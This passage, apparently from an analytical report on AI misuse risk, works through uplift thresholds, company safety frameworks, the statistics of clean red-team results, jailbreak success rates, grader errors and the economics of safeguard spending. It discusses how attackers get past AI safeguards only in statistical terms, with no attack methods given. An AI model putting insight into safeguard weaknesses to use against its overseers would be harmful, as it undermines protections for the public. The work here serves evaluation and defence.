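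Vaccaro and colleagues would report the unguarded AI's uplift in this example as a ratio of 10. A ratio is convenient for comparing tasks, but it can't be checked against T. A rise from one success in a million attempts to one in 100,000 is also tenfold, but at 100 attempts a year it would add less than one expected death.

The number of attempts may also depend on the AI, although Clymer and colleagues treat it as fixed. Suppose that people hear about AI-designed weapons and attempts double to 200. Even if the safeguards defeat all of these people, 200 attempts at 0.1% produce 200 expected deaths, 100 more than before. That uplift is twice the threshold of 50, and no improvement to the safeguards could bring it below the threshold.

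Clymer and colleagues point out that a more resilient society lowers the harm from each successful attack. If better detection and vaccines halved the deaths per successful attack, the acceptable *p* in the original example would double to about 11%. For a funder, such measures outside the AI system may be cheaper than halving *p*.

### Where a threshold could come from

Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer translate the risk levels in its own safety framework into numbers. They don't propose a value for T, but older industries have had to choose one.

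Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, set out limits for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later applied the same approach across industry. It regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable in almost all circumstances, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In between, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means taking every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This standard goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway.

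These limits give strange results for AI, because a model that helps someone start an epidemic endangers everyone, not just the people who work in a factory or live near it. A yearly risk of 1 in a million per person counts as broadly acceptable under these limits, but across 8 billion people it comes to 8,000 deaths a year, which few people would accept from a chatbot.

HSE has a separate limit for large accidents. It suggests that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. In the invented example, the AI causes 0.9*p* extra successful attacks a year. Keeping that below 1 in 5,000 would require *p* to be under about 0.02%, and T would be 0.2 deaths a year, compared with 8,000 under the same regulator's other limit. The stricter limit seems to fit catastrophic misuse better, but HSE meant it for one industrial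 site among many, and a developer would have to explain why it should apply to a product used worldwide.

ALARP is easier to transfer, and it makes stopping harder. Suppose the developer gets *p* down to 5%, for an uplift of 45 deaths a year. With a T of 50, it could stop under the rule in the safety case. Under ALARP it would have to consider the cost of the next improvement. Halving *p* again would prevent 22.5 expected deaths a year. British government appraisals value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so the improvement is worth about £45 million a year. The developer would have to make it unless the cost were far higher than that.

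The European Union's approach is less numerical. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must set acceptance criteria for each systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The criteria must include a safety margin and measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and companies may add estimates of probability and harm to the tiers. A company must not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. It must write down and justify its criteria, but it chooses how strict they are.

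### What companies have committed to

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is partly a response to the EU code. It defines a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This definition covers only the size of an incident, so it isn't the kind of threshold Clymer and colleagues want. OpenAI might accept a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills 50 people and reject a one-in-ten chance, but the framework doesn't give the highest probability it would accept. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels". It estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons and cyberattacks, but it hasn't published a limit to compare those estimates with.

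OpenAI (2026) says its older *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework rules out deploying a highly capable model until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. It defines severe harm as starting at thousands of deaths or injuries, so OpenAI's two published definitions differ by a factor of at least 20.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July and was the newest version Anthropic listed on December 2. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that users won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it. It promises more firmly to keep its classifiers at least as robust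 as its first generation. People could measure that robustness, but the promise sets a minimum strength for the safeguard rather than a limit on the remaining risk.

Until February 2026, the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 replaced this with separate lists of what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do, on the grounds that one careful company can't make the world safe by pausing alone. The research group GovAI judged in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that admitting such limits is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow, but worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

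Anthropic does use numbers elsewhere. Its threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the rate of progress, and it has to publish a risk report every three to six months. These reports must analyse the absolute risk left after safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its conclusions about the risk that models act against their developers' intentions in terms such as "low" and "very unlikely".

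Other companies' frameworks have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company defined its acceptable risk as a combination of severity and probability, and none set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

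SaferAI scored documents, so a company that manages risk well but writes little about it would do badly. It also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. And it finished before Anthropic's version 3.0 appeared. In this table, the OpenAI and Anthropic entries come from their 2026 documents and the others from the versions that SaferAI scored:

| Company | How the framework describes the harm | How it describes too much risk |
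|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Above "acceptable levels" |
| Anthropic | "Catastrophic harm" | Users "significantly more likely" to cause it |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion | "Material and unjustifiable" |
| Meta | Listed outcomes, such as widespread losses from scams | Above "moderate levels" |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", not defined | "Heightened risk" |

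Readers can interpret words like these very differently. The Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored required that people with realistic resources be "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. On the fixed scale that British intelligence analysts use for such terms, "highly unlikely" means a probability of 10% to 20%. If 10% to 20% of attackers persisted in the invented example, the uplift would be 90 to 180 deaths a year, well over the threshold of 50. Anthropic may have meant something much stricter, but nobody outside the company can tell from the phrase.

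Companies can also reduce their apparent risk by changing what they compare it with. The bottom row of the table of errors shows uplift falling to zero when attackers do just as well without the AI, which could happen if a competitor sells an equally capable model with weak safeguards. Each company could then truthfully report that its own model adds nothing, while the expected toll stays at 1,000 deaths a year. The policies that SaferAI scored allowed both OpenAI and Anthropic to take competitors into account this way. Anthropic's current policy still does, but it requires the company to acknowledge significant absolute risk and to get its board's approval if the comparison plays a major part in a decision. A cleaner solution is to fix the date of the comparison. OpenAI measures the help its models give to novices against the tools available in 2021, so a careless competitor can't make that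 help look smaller.

### Is a guess better than no number?

One objection is that nobody knows enough to justify a figure such as 180 deaths a year. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Choosing cautious values for every input doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate may then be so high that developers learn to ignore it. A company could also choose its inputs to get the answer it wants. In the invented example, halving the attempts, the deaths per success and the success rate with AI reduces the uplift at *p* = 20% from 180 to 20 deaths a year. None of the three changes would look unreasonable, but together they change the result from a clear failure to a comfortable pass.

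Collman, Rogero and Brewer make the opposite accusation in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, arguing that a company that goes ahead without a number has still decided that the risk is low enough, and has hidden that judgement from scrutiny. They write for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that advanced AI is likely to end in disaster. They want companies to publish the total risk they expect to cause, how reliable they think their safeguards are, how much residual risk they will accept, and how they arrived at each figure. Even guesses should be published, so that others can say what is wrong with them. They suspect that companies avoid this because an honest estimate would be too alarming to publish. The frameworks they reviewed date from early 2025 or before, but their complaint about missing limits applies equally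 to the OpenAI and Anthropic documents of 2026.

Collman and colleagues cite NASA as an organisation that publishes such estimates. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Two shuttles were eventually lost in 135 flights. The managers' figure gave false confidence, which supports the objection. But it also gave the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the investigating commission, a specific claim to challenge. He pointed out that the figure implied NASA could fly a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one, an argument he couldn't have made if the managers had just said "very unlikely".

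On balance, publishing a number seems better than not publishing one, provided that the company also publishes the inputs. On its own, "20 deaths a year, below our limit of 50" would be no easier to check than "acceptable levels". But if the company also published its assumption of 50 attempts a year, a terrorism researcher who thought the true figure was 500 could explain why, and the company would have to recalculate or defend its guess.

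## How much does a clean test result prove?

In the risk calculation, a red team's results determine *p*, the share of attackers the safeguards don't stop. The best possible result is a clean test, in which nobody gets through. A clean test limits how often a safeguard can be failing, but the limit is looser than most people would guess, and for rare, catastrophic failures it can be almost useless.

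### The rule of three

Suppose a safeguard fails on a share *f* of harmful attempts, and testers make *n* attempts, none of which affects another. The safeguard stops each attempt with probability 1 − *f*, so it stops all of them with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit on *f* is the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

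Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) ≈ −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is very close to −*f*, so *f* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read that an operation has a complication rate of zero, or who have not yet had a serious complication themselves. The rule works for more than about 30 patients. FAR.AI's $14,200 lower bound on the cost of a jailbreak uses the same factor of three.

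If a safeguard stops 3,000 attempts out of 3,000, its failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.1%, the safeguard would still let through 1,000 of every million harmful attempts. To bring the limit down to 10 in a million, testers would need 300,000 attempts with no failures.

The 95% upper limit is higher than a best guess would be. Someone who started out thinking every failure rate equally likely would, after 3,000 clean attempts, expect a rate of about 1 in 3,000. Another standard way of representing ignorance gives about 1 in 6,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% limits in later calculations to be cautious can backfire. For example, suppose an old classifier let through 30 of 5,000 attempts (0.6%) and a new one has stopped all 300 it has faced. The new one's upper limit is 1%, which is higher than the old one's,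 so a developer comparing the limits would keep the old classifier even though the new one is probably better.

### Common failures and rare ones

A developer usually wants to know whether a safeguard is acceptable or not, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far a test can settle that. Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given a fixed testing budget. For a clean benchmark of *n* independent prompts, the factor is

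Λ = [(1 − *f*<sub>u</sub>)/(1 − *f*<sub>s</sub>)]<sup>*n*</sup>

where *f*<sub>u</sub> is the failure rate of an unsafe model and *f*<sub>s</sub> that of an acceptable one. Multiplying the odds that the model is unsafe by Λ gives the new odds. A Λ of 1 means that the test has taught the developer nothing, and the ceiling is the value of Λ at the largest *n* the developer can afford.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur assumes that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one. If the two rates are 0.5% and 1%, Λ is 0.07, and a developer who thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe should put the chance that it is unsafe at 7% after a clean result. With rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, Λ is 0.77 and the chance falls only from 50% to 44%. With rates of 0.005% and 0.01%, it falls only to 49%.

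The number of prompts needed for a given shift is roughly −ln Λ/(*f*<sub>u</sub> − *f*<sub>s</sub>), so it grows tenfold each time the failures become ten times rarer:

| What the clean result should achieve | Unsafe model fails 1% of the time | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unsafe model has less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of being unsafe fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
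| Odds of being unsafe fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The first row repeats the rule of three. Which row a developer should use depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the bottom row.

Kaur compared these requirements with eight public test suites of between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven of the eight are big enough to meet the 5% standard for failures that happen 1% of the time. None is big enough for failures that happen 0.1% of the time, and at that rate an unsafe model would show no failures on AdvBench 59% of the time. At 0.001%, the suites would need roughly 140 to 1,200 times as many prompts as they have.

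In the audit, Kaur assumes the failure rates and uses only the number of prompts from each suite. The smallest suite, XSTest, measures over-refusal with harmless prompts, and the largest, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice quiz, so neither shows how often a model gives harmful help. But the arithmetic would apply to any suite of the same size, including a company's private one.

Kaur also argues that a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than a test with one. With 520 prompts and a suspected failure rate of 1%, it is 1.4 times as strong. Both results are evidence of safety, because an unsafe model would have failed about five times. When the suspected rate is below about 0.13%, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, and it counts against the model. For catastrophic harms, then, one confirmed failure should be enough to restart work that seemed finished after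 a long clean run.

Measuring improvement takes even more data. A manager needs to test each version on about 3,700 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting that the last retraining halved a 1% failure rate. With only a few hundred prompts, two retrainings that seem to make no difference may have produced improvements too small for the test to detect.

### What counts as one attempt

These formulas assume that attempts are independent, but test prompts rarely are. Developers often write a few templates and vary the wording, so a safeguard that stops one version will probably stop the others. Suppose the 3,000 prompts are 120 templates with 25 variations each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. The test then counts as about 880 independent prompts, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises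 from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Kaur describes this correction as an approximation, but this correlation always weakens a clean result.

Kaur counts 100 attempts by one expert as a single trial if each attempt is based on what happened in the last. A single trial can still be strong evidence. If such a campaign would break 90% of unsafe safeguards and only 10% of acceptable ones, failing to break a safeguard divides the odds that it is unsafe by 9. A benchmark aimed at a 0.1% failure rate would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to reduce the odds as much. If the campaign would still break 90% of unsafe safeguards but also 85% of acceptable ones, failing to break a safeguard divides the odds by only 1.5.

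A developer can estimate the first of these percentages by having the same testers attack a model with known weaknesses. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could be used for this, but almost none report how often their testers succeed against them. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a month of failed attacks means the safeguard is strong or the testers are weak.

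The attempts also have to resemble what real attackers will do. A safeguard could stop every English request in a test and fail on every request in another language, and adding more English prompts would not reveal the failure. Kaur shows that a clean test sets no limit on failures after release unless the developer can justify an assumption linking test results to those failures. Such assumptions have often been wrong. Several defences that passed tests with fixed attacks later failed against people who adapted.

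### From one attempt to fifty

Most safeguards don't get a clean result anyway, and a low failure rate is easy to mistake for one. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that runs red-teaming contests, gives GPT-6.2 Astra a 1.4% chance of a break within one attempt on chemical misuse, as of November 17, 2026. The figure for biological misuse is 2.9%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 would be

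1 − (1 − 0.014)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 51%

for chemical misuse and 77% for biological misuse. The earlier calculation for long cyber projects, where 50 requests in a row had to get through, worked in the developer's favour. Here the attacker needs only one success.

The true figure could be much lower or higher than 51%, because real attempts aren't independent. An average of 1.4% could mean that every request has a 1.4% chance of getting through. It could also mean that 1.4% of requests always get through and the rest never do, in which case repeating a request 50 times is no better than making it once. For someone who repeats one request, unequal chances can only bring the figure down from 51%. But attackers who learn from each refusal or share what worked can push it up.

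In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2, an older open-weight model, under 49 settings. Under most settings, a single response was harmful about 20% of the time. The chance of getting at least one harmful response in 49 tries varied far more, because some settings gave many requests a small chance of producing one while others concentrated the harmful responses in a few requests, a difference that a single average doesn't show.

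Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. In Gray Swan's contest figures, 4,508 red-teamers sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, or 2.8% of the time, but only 1,179 of them ever succeeded. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of working, someone who sent the average number, about 1,260, would almost certainly have succeeded. Some contestants probably gave up early, and at that rate a person who stops after ten messages has a 75% chance of finding nothing. But those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that a developer should worry less about the average attempt than about a fairly small number of skilled and persistent people.

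### Whether two success rates can be compared

Developers often judge progress by comparing attack success rates, either between models or before and after a fix. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of these comparisons are invalid because the rates measure different things. In one published comparison, a new attack method scored 89% and an established one 31%. The first figure came from picking the most harmful-looking of 392 responses to each request, and the second from a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392, so the extra responses may explain most of the gap.

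Test requests can be a poor measure of harm. Another study reported that models often broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues read its ten test prompts on the subject and found only one that would clearly have broken the rules if answered. Results also depend on the form of the test. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) found that the same models ranked in a different order when attacks ran over several turns instead of one.

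After the attacks are run, another model usually judges which ones succeeded. If this grader makes different mistakes on different systems, equally safe systems can get different scores. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the grader correctly judges 80% of the responses from each. It reports a success rate of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because it misses more successful attacks on the first and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second.

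Timm and colleagues checked FAR.AI's grader against human labels on 600 responses. It missed 58 of 246 true jailbreaks (23.6%) and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. Reviewers also rechecked the 84 responses where the grader and human had disagreed, without knowing either verdict, and reversed the human label in 18 cases.

The 23.6% probably understates how often the grader misses jailbreaks. All of the missed jailbreaks came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and for those two models Timm and colleagues picked roughly equal numbers of responses that the grader had flagged and responses it had passed. About 28% of the passed responses were jailbreaks. In a full run where the grader flagged only a fifth of responses, the same error rates would mean it missed more than half of all true jailbreaks. The sample contained no true jailbreaks from the two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7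 and GPT-5.5, so it can't show how often the grader would miss jailbreaks from those models.

If a grader misses a random quarter of successes, the upper limit on the success rate after 3,000 clean attempts rises only modestly, from 0.1% to about 0.13%. It is much worse if the grader always misses one kind of success, because running more attempts would never reveal it.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Until there is one, success rates are most useful for comparing versions of the same system, using the same requests, the same number of tries, and a grader that people have checked on both versions.

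### Estimating what nobody has found yet

A bug bounty raises a different question, because the developer already knows of many failures and wants to know how many remain to be found. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good invented a way to estimate this while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new is

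number of things seen exactly once ÷ total number of observations

The share of reports whose finding appears in no other report is a good estimate of the chance that the next report will reveal a new weakness. Any of the reports could have arrived last, and it would have revealed a new weakness only if no other report described the same one. If a bounty has received 200 reports, and 12 weaknesses appear in only one report each, the estimate is 12/200, or 6%.

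Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, proposed using the estimate to decide when to stop automated testing. He had met a company whose testing program helped certify medical devices, and learned that the certification scheme didn't specify how much testing was enough, so individual researchers decided from experience. Böhme suggested that certifiers set a maximum for the chance of a new discovery, and that testers continue until the estimate falls below it.

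He also gives formulas for how much longer that would take, using the number of findings that appear exactly twice. If the bounty had six of these, the estimated number of undiscovered weaknesses would be 12²/(2 × 6), or 12. Another 200 reports should reveal seven or eight of them and bring the 6% down to about 2%. Getting to 1% would take about 360 more reports instead of 200. Böhme's *STADS* found that estimates based on recent gaps between new findings were unreliable, which counts against the simpler rule of stopping when those gaps get long enough.

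Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, showed that the estimate comes out too high when one test reveals many connected things at once. Testers who relied on it wasted seven times as much time as those who used a corrected version, which counts the tests that found something unique instead of counting the unique things. If all 12 of the bounty's one-off findings came from a single long report, the corrected estimate would be 1/200, or 0.5%. The estimate also comes out too high when a bounty pays only the first person to report a weakness, because hunters have little reason to send in duplicates and almost every finding will look unique.

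Copying has the opposite effect. *Just Wing It* (2024) proves that when each observation depends strongly on the one before, the estimate can stay too low no matter how much data comes in. Suppose 100 of the 200 reports imitated a jailbreak that had spread online. Without them, the estimate would be 12/100, or 12%. Including them halves it to 6%, even though nobody has learned more about the safeguard.

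The result of even a well-run bounty applies only to attackers like those who took part. Böhme limits his claim to attackers with similar or fewer resources and no better tools. It also excludes weaknesses that the testers' methods couldn't reach or their checks couldn't recognise. The estimate treats all findings alike, so the 6% could be the chance of another trivial failure or of a universal jailbreak.

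The most serious difficulty is that the estimate assumes the chance of finding a given weakness stays the same, while hunters who build on earlier findings get better at it. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studied testing programs that adapt in this way and found that the standard estimators put the remaining risk substantially too low. An engineer who stopped when the estimate reached the target might have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer. A high estimate from a bounty is therefore a fairly good reason to keep testing, but a low one is a much weaker reason to stop.

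## When does further work stop being worth its cost?

A developer needs more than a good estimate of how many failures remain to decide whether to keep looking for them. Another month of red-teaming costs about as much as the last one and usually finds less. Under the criterion of return on further work, the developer compares that cost with the harm the extra work would prevent. Economists have been making the same comparison for ordinary computer security for more than twenty years.

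### Spending until the last dollar saves a dollar

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. In their model, *v* is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more, and *L* is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. The expected loss is therefore *vL*. Spending *z* dollars lowers the probability of success from *v* to *S*(*z*), which gives a net benefit of

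[*v* − *S*(*z*)] × *L* − *z*

The net benefit of spending on a safeguard is the reduction in expected loss minus the amount spent. It is largest when the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. For example, suppose a successful attack would cause a loss *L* of $400,000, and spending *z* dollars lowers the probability of success from 1 to *S*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *z*/100,000). The first $100,000 halves the expected loss to $200,000. A second $100,000 would lower it to about $133,000, saving only $67,000. The best amount to spend is exactly $100,000, a quarter of the original expected loss, because at that point one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by about one dollar.

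The model's best-known result is Gordon and Loeb's proof that, for two broad families of *S*(*z*), the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), which Gordon and Loeb wrote with Lei Zhou, reports that mathematicians have since extended the bound to many other functions and that other researchers have found exceptions.

The same paper works through the decision for an invented manufacturer that spends in steps of $1 million. One of its databases would cost $100 million to lose and has a 60% chance of a breach. After *z* million dollars of spending, the chance is 0.6/(1 + *z*)², which gives these figures:

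| Total spent | Expected loss | Saved by the last $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $60 million | – |
| $1 million | $15 million | $45 million |
| $2 million | $6.7 million | $8.3 million |
| $3 million | $3.8 million | $2.9 million |
| $4 million | $2.4 million | $1.35 million |
| $5 million | $1.7 million | $0.73 million |

The firm should stop at $4 million, because a fifth million would reduce the expected loss by only $730,000. The $4 million is less than 7% of the original expected loss. A manager who mistook the 37% ceiling for a budget would spend $22 million.

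The fourth million is worth spending only if the firm has no better use for it. Suppose a breach of another database would cost $20 million and has a 40% chance of happening, and spending lowers that risk in the same way. The first million spent there would save $6 million, over four times as much as the fourth million would save here. A research manager with a fixed number of people usually faces a similar choice, and may be right to move someone off a safeguard even if their work on it would still be worthwhile.

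Gordon and Loeb also show that the weakest system isn't always the best place to spend. In their second family of functions, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm should spend nothing on it. With *L* at $400,000 and a typical setting for how well spending works, protection pays only if *v* is between about 0.1 and 0.7. A funder choosing between safeguards should therefore ask how much a grant would improve each one, which may have little to do with how weak it is now.

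### Where the 37% stops applying

Several of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions fit AI safeguards badly. They assume even a small amount of spending helps, because the firm already has some security in place, but a new classifier may cost a great deal before it blocks anything. They also assume the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it is indifferent between a 1% chance of losing $100 million and a certain loss of $1 million. They exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, so their 37% cap was never meant to apply to spending on safeguards against biological weapons.

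They also hold the probability of an attack fixed, but real attackers respond to what they see. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) relaxes this assumption by letting attacks come in clusters, as they might after a jailbreak starts to circulate. Ebel and Mitra go further in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), where the attacker weighs costs and gains to decide whether to attack and how hard. They find that a defender may do best to spend as much as the whole potential loss, and that the Gordon–Loeb model recommends spending too little over a wide range of starting conditions.

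The rule of comparing the next dollar spent with the loss it would prevent still holds. But to apply it to a safeguard, a developer needs to know how much protection more testing adds and how attackers will respond.

### How long until the flaws are gone?

Majumdar and Chavan (2026) take up both questions in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. They start with a safeguard that has a fixed number of flaws, *N*, where a flaw is an attack the safeguard doesn't yet stop. In each round of testing, every remaining flaw has a chance of at least ε of being found. The developer repairs every flaw that is found, and the repairs last.

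A given flaw then survives *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)<sup>*t*</sup>, which is no more than *e*<sup>−ε*t*</sup>. The probability that at least one of the *N* flaws survives can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, *Ne*<sup>−ε*t*</sup>. To bring that sum down to δ, the developer needs

*t* ≥ ln(*N*/δ)/ε

With 1,000 flaws, a 1% chance of finding each one per round and δ at 5%, this comes to 991 rounds. With 10,000 flaws, it would be 1,221 rounds, only 23% more. But if the chance of finding each flaw were 0.1%, the 1,000 flaws would take 9,904 rounds. The number of rounds therefore depends much more on how hard each flaw is to find than on how many flaws there are.

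The returns fall off quickly. If each of the 1,000 flaws has exactly a 1% chance of being cleared per round, the first 100 rounds clear 634 on average, the next 100 clear 232, and the next 100 clear 85. About seven remain after 500 rounds, and the developer spends the other 491 rounds on them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the remaining flaws let an attacker do. It is not worth 491 rounds if all seven only produce rude poems, but it might be if even one is a universal jailbreak for biology.

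Majumdar and Chavan say that the guarantee depends on repairs working and lasting. If a repair succeeds only half the time, ε is effectively halved, and the number of rounds rises from 991 to 1,981. Later training can also undo earlier safety training, which would bring back old flaws. The number of flaws may also grow as models handle longer conversations and use more tools, in which case the developer may never fix them all.

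### Repairing families of flaws

So far, each repair has fixed a single flaw. Majumdar and Chavan also consider repairs that block a family of related attacks at once, which can save a great deal.

Suppose each test now tries one attack, drawn at random from 1,000 that all work at first. When *k* of them remain unrepaired, the chance that a draw hits one is *k*/1,000, so the average wait for the next is 1,000/*k* draws. Adding up the waits from *k* = 1,000 down to *k* = 1 gives

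1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 7,485 draws

Finding the last flaw takes 1,000 draws on average, more than finding the first 500 combined. If the 1,000 attacks fall into ten families of 100, and one repair fixes a whole family, then by the same calculation it takes about 29 draws on average to find all ten families.

Falling returns may therefore mean that the team is doing the wrong kind of work. If engineers have been patching jailbreaks one at a time, a month of research into what the jailbreaks have in common may achieve much more than another month of patching. This depends on the jailbreaks really belonging to families, and a repair that appears to fix a family may only fix the examples the team has seen. Some families are also rare. One that turns up once in 1,000 draws will take 1,000 draws to find on average, even if a single repair would then fix it.

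### Stopping while attacks still succeed

Majumdar and Chavan then ask how much effort a developer should put into finding flaws. They treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a decision and the other responds after seeing it. The developer chooses a discovery rate *m*, and the attacker then chooses how hard to search. Both race to find the same flaw. If the developer finds it first, it closes the flaw before the attacker can use it. Otherwise, the attacker can use the flaw until the developer repairs it.

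With the speed of repair held fixed, an attacker who searches at rate *x* wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *m*). Searching costs money, so the attacker picks the *x* that gives the best return. Let *M* be the attacker's gain from a success divided by the cost of one unit of search. The best choice is then *x* = √(*Mm*) − *m*, and the attacker succeeds with probability

1 − √(*m*/*M*)

At *m* = *M* this is zero, because searching no longer pays and the attacker gives up.

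In an invented example, each compromise causes an expected loss, *A*, of $3.2 million. The developer's discovery rate, *m*, is now 1, and the rate needed to deter the attacker, *M*, is 16. The expected loss per attack opportunity is *A*(1 − √(*m*/*M*)), so one more unit of discovery reduces it by about *A*/(2√(*Mm*)). This reduction is $400,000 when the rate is 1 and $100,000 when it reaches 16. The developer should therefore buy no more discovery if a unit costs over $400,000, and enough to deter the attacker if a unit costs under $100,000.

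In between, the developer should stop partway, at the rate where the price κ equals the saving:

*m* = *A*²/(4κ²*M*)

At $200,000 a unit, the best rate is 4. These are the totals for each attack opportunity:

| Developer's rate | Attacker's rate | Attacks that succeed | Extra spending | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% | $0 | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | $0.6 million | $1.6 million | $2.2 million |
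| 9 | 3 | 25% | $1.6 million | $0.8 million | $2.4 million |
| 16 | 0 | 0% | $3.0 million | $0 | $3.0 million |

Going from a rate of 4 to 5 would cost $200,000 and avoid only about $189,000 of expected loss. If the $3.2 million covers everything that goes wrong, the developer is right to stop at 4 and spend the money elsewhere, even though half of all attack opportunities still succeed.

In the table, the attacker's rate rises from 3 to 4 as the developer's rate rises. An attacker who still expects to profit may search harder to keep up with a better defence, so more attack activity after an improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the improvement failed.

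The example also shows why the 37% ceiling does not hold when attackers respond. If a unit of discovery costs $100,000, the developer should pay $1.5 million for all 15 extra units, which is 62.5% of the $2.4 million it would otherwise expect to lose.

These results depend on *A* and *M*, and Majumdar and Chavan call their own settings illustrative. FAR.AI's leaderboard gives a rough idea of what a search for jailbreaks costs an attacker, but estimating *M* also requires knowing what success is worth to that attacker. This might be a sum of money for a fraudster, but success has no obvious monetary value for someone who wants to start an epidemic, and such a person may keep trying long after a profit-seeker would have quit.

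### Whose loss counts?

The $3.2 million in the example is the developer's loss, and people outside the company may lose much more. If a chatbot helps someone release a pathogen, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers.

Suppose each compromise also costs outsiders $3.2 million, bringing the total loss to $6.4 million. The best rate rises with the square of the loss, so doubling the loss raises the rate from 4 to 16. At $200,000 a unit, full deterrence is now the cheapest option for the company and outsiders combined, costing $3.0 million compared with $3.8 million for stopping at 4. If the company counted only its own costs, it would still stop at 4.

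Or suppose that $3.2 million is the whole loss and the company bears half of it. Another unit of discovery would cost $200,000 and save the company at most that much, so the company would buy none. That would be rational for the company, but attackers would still succeed 75% of the time.

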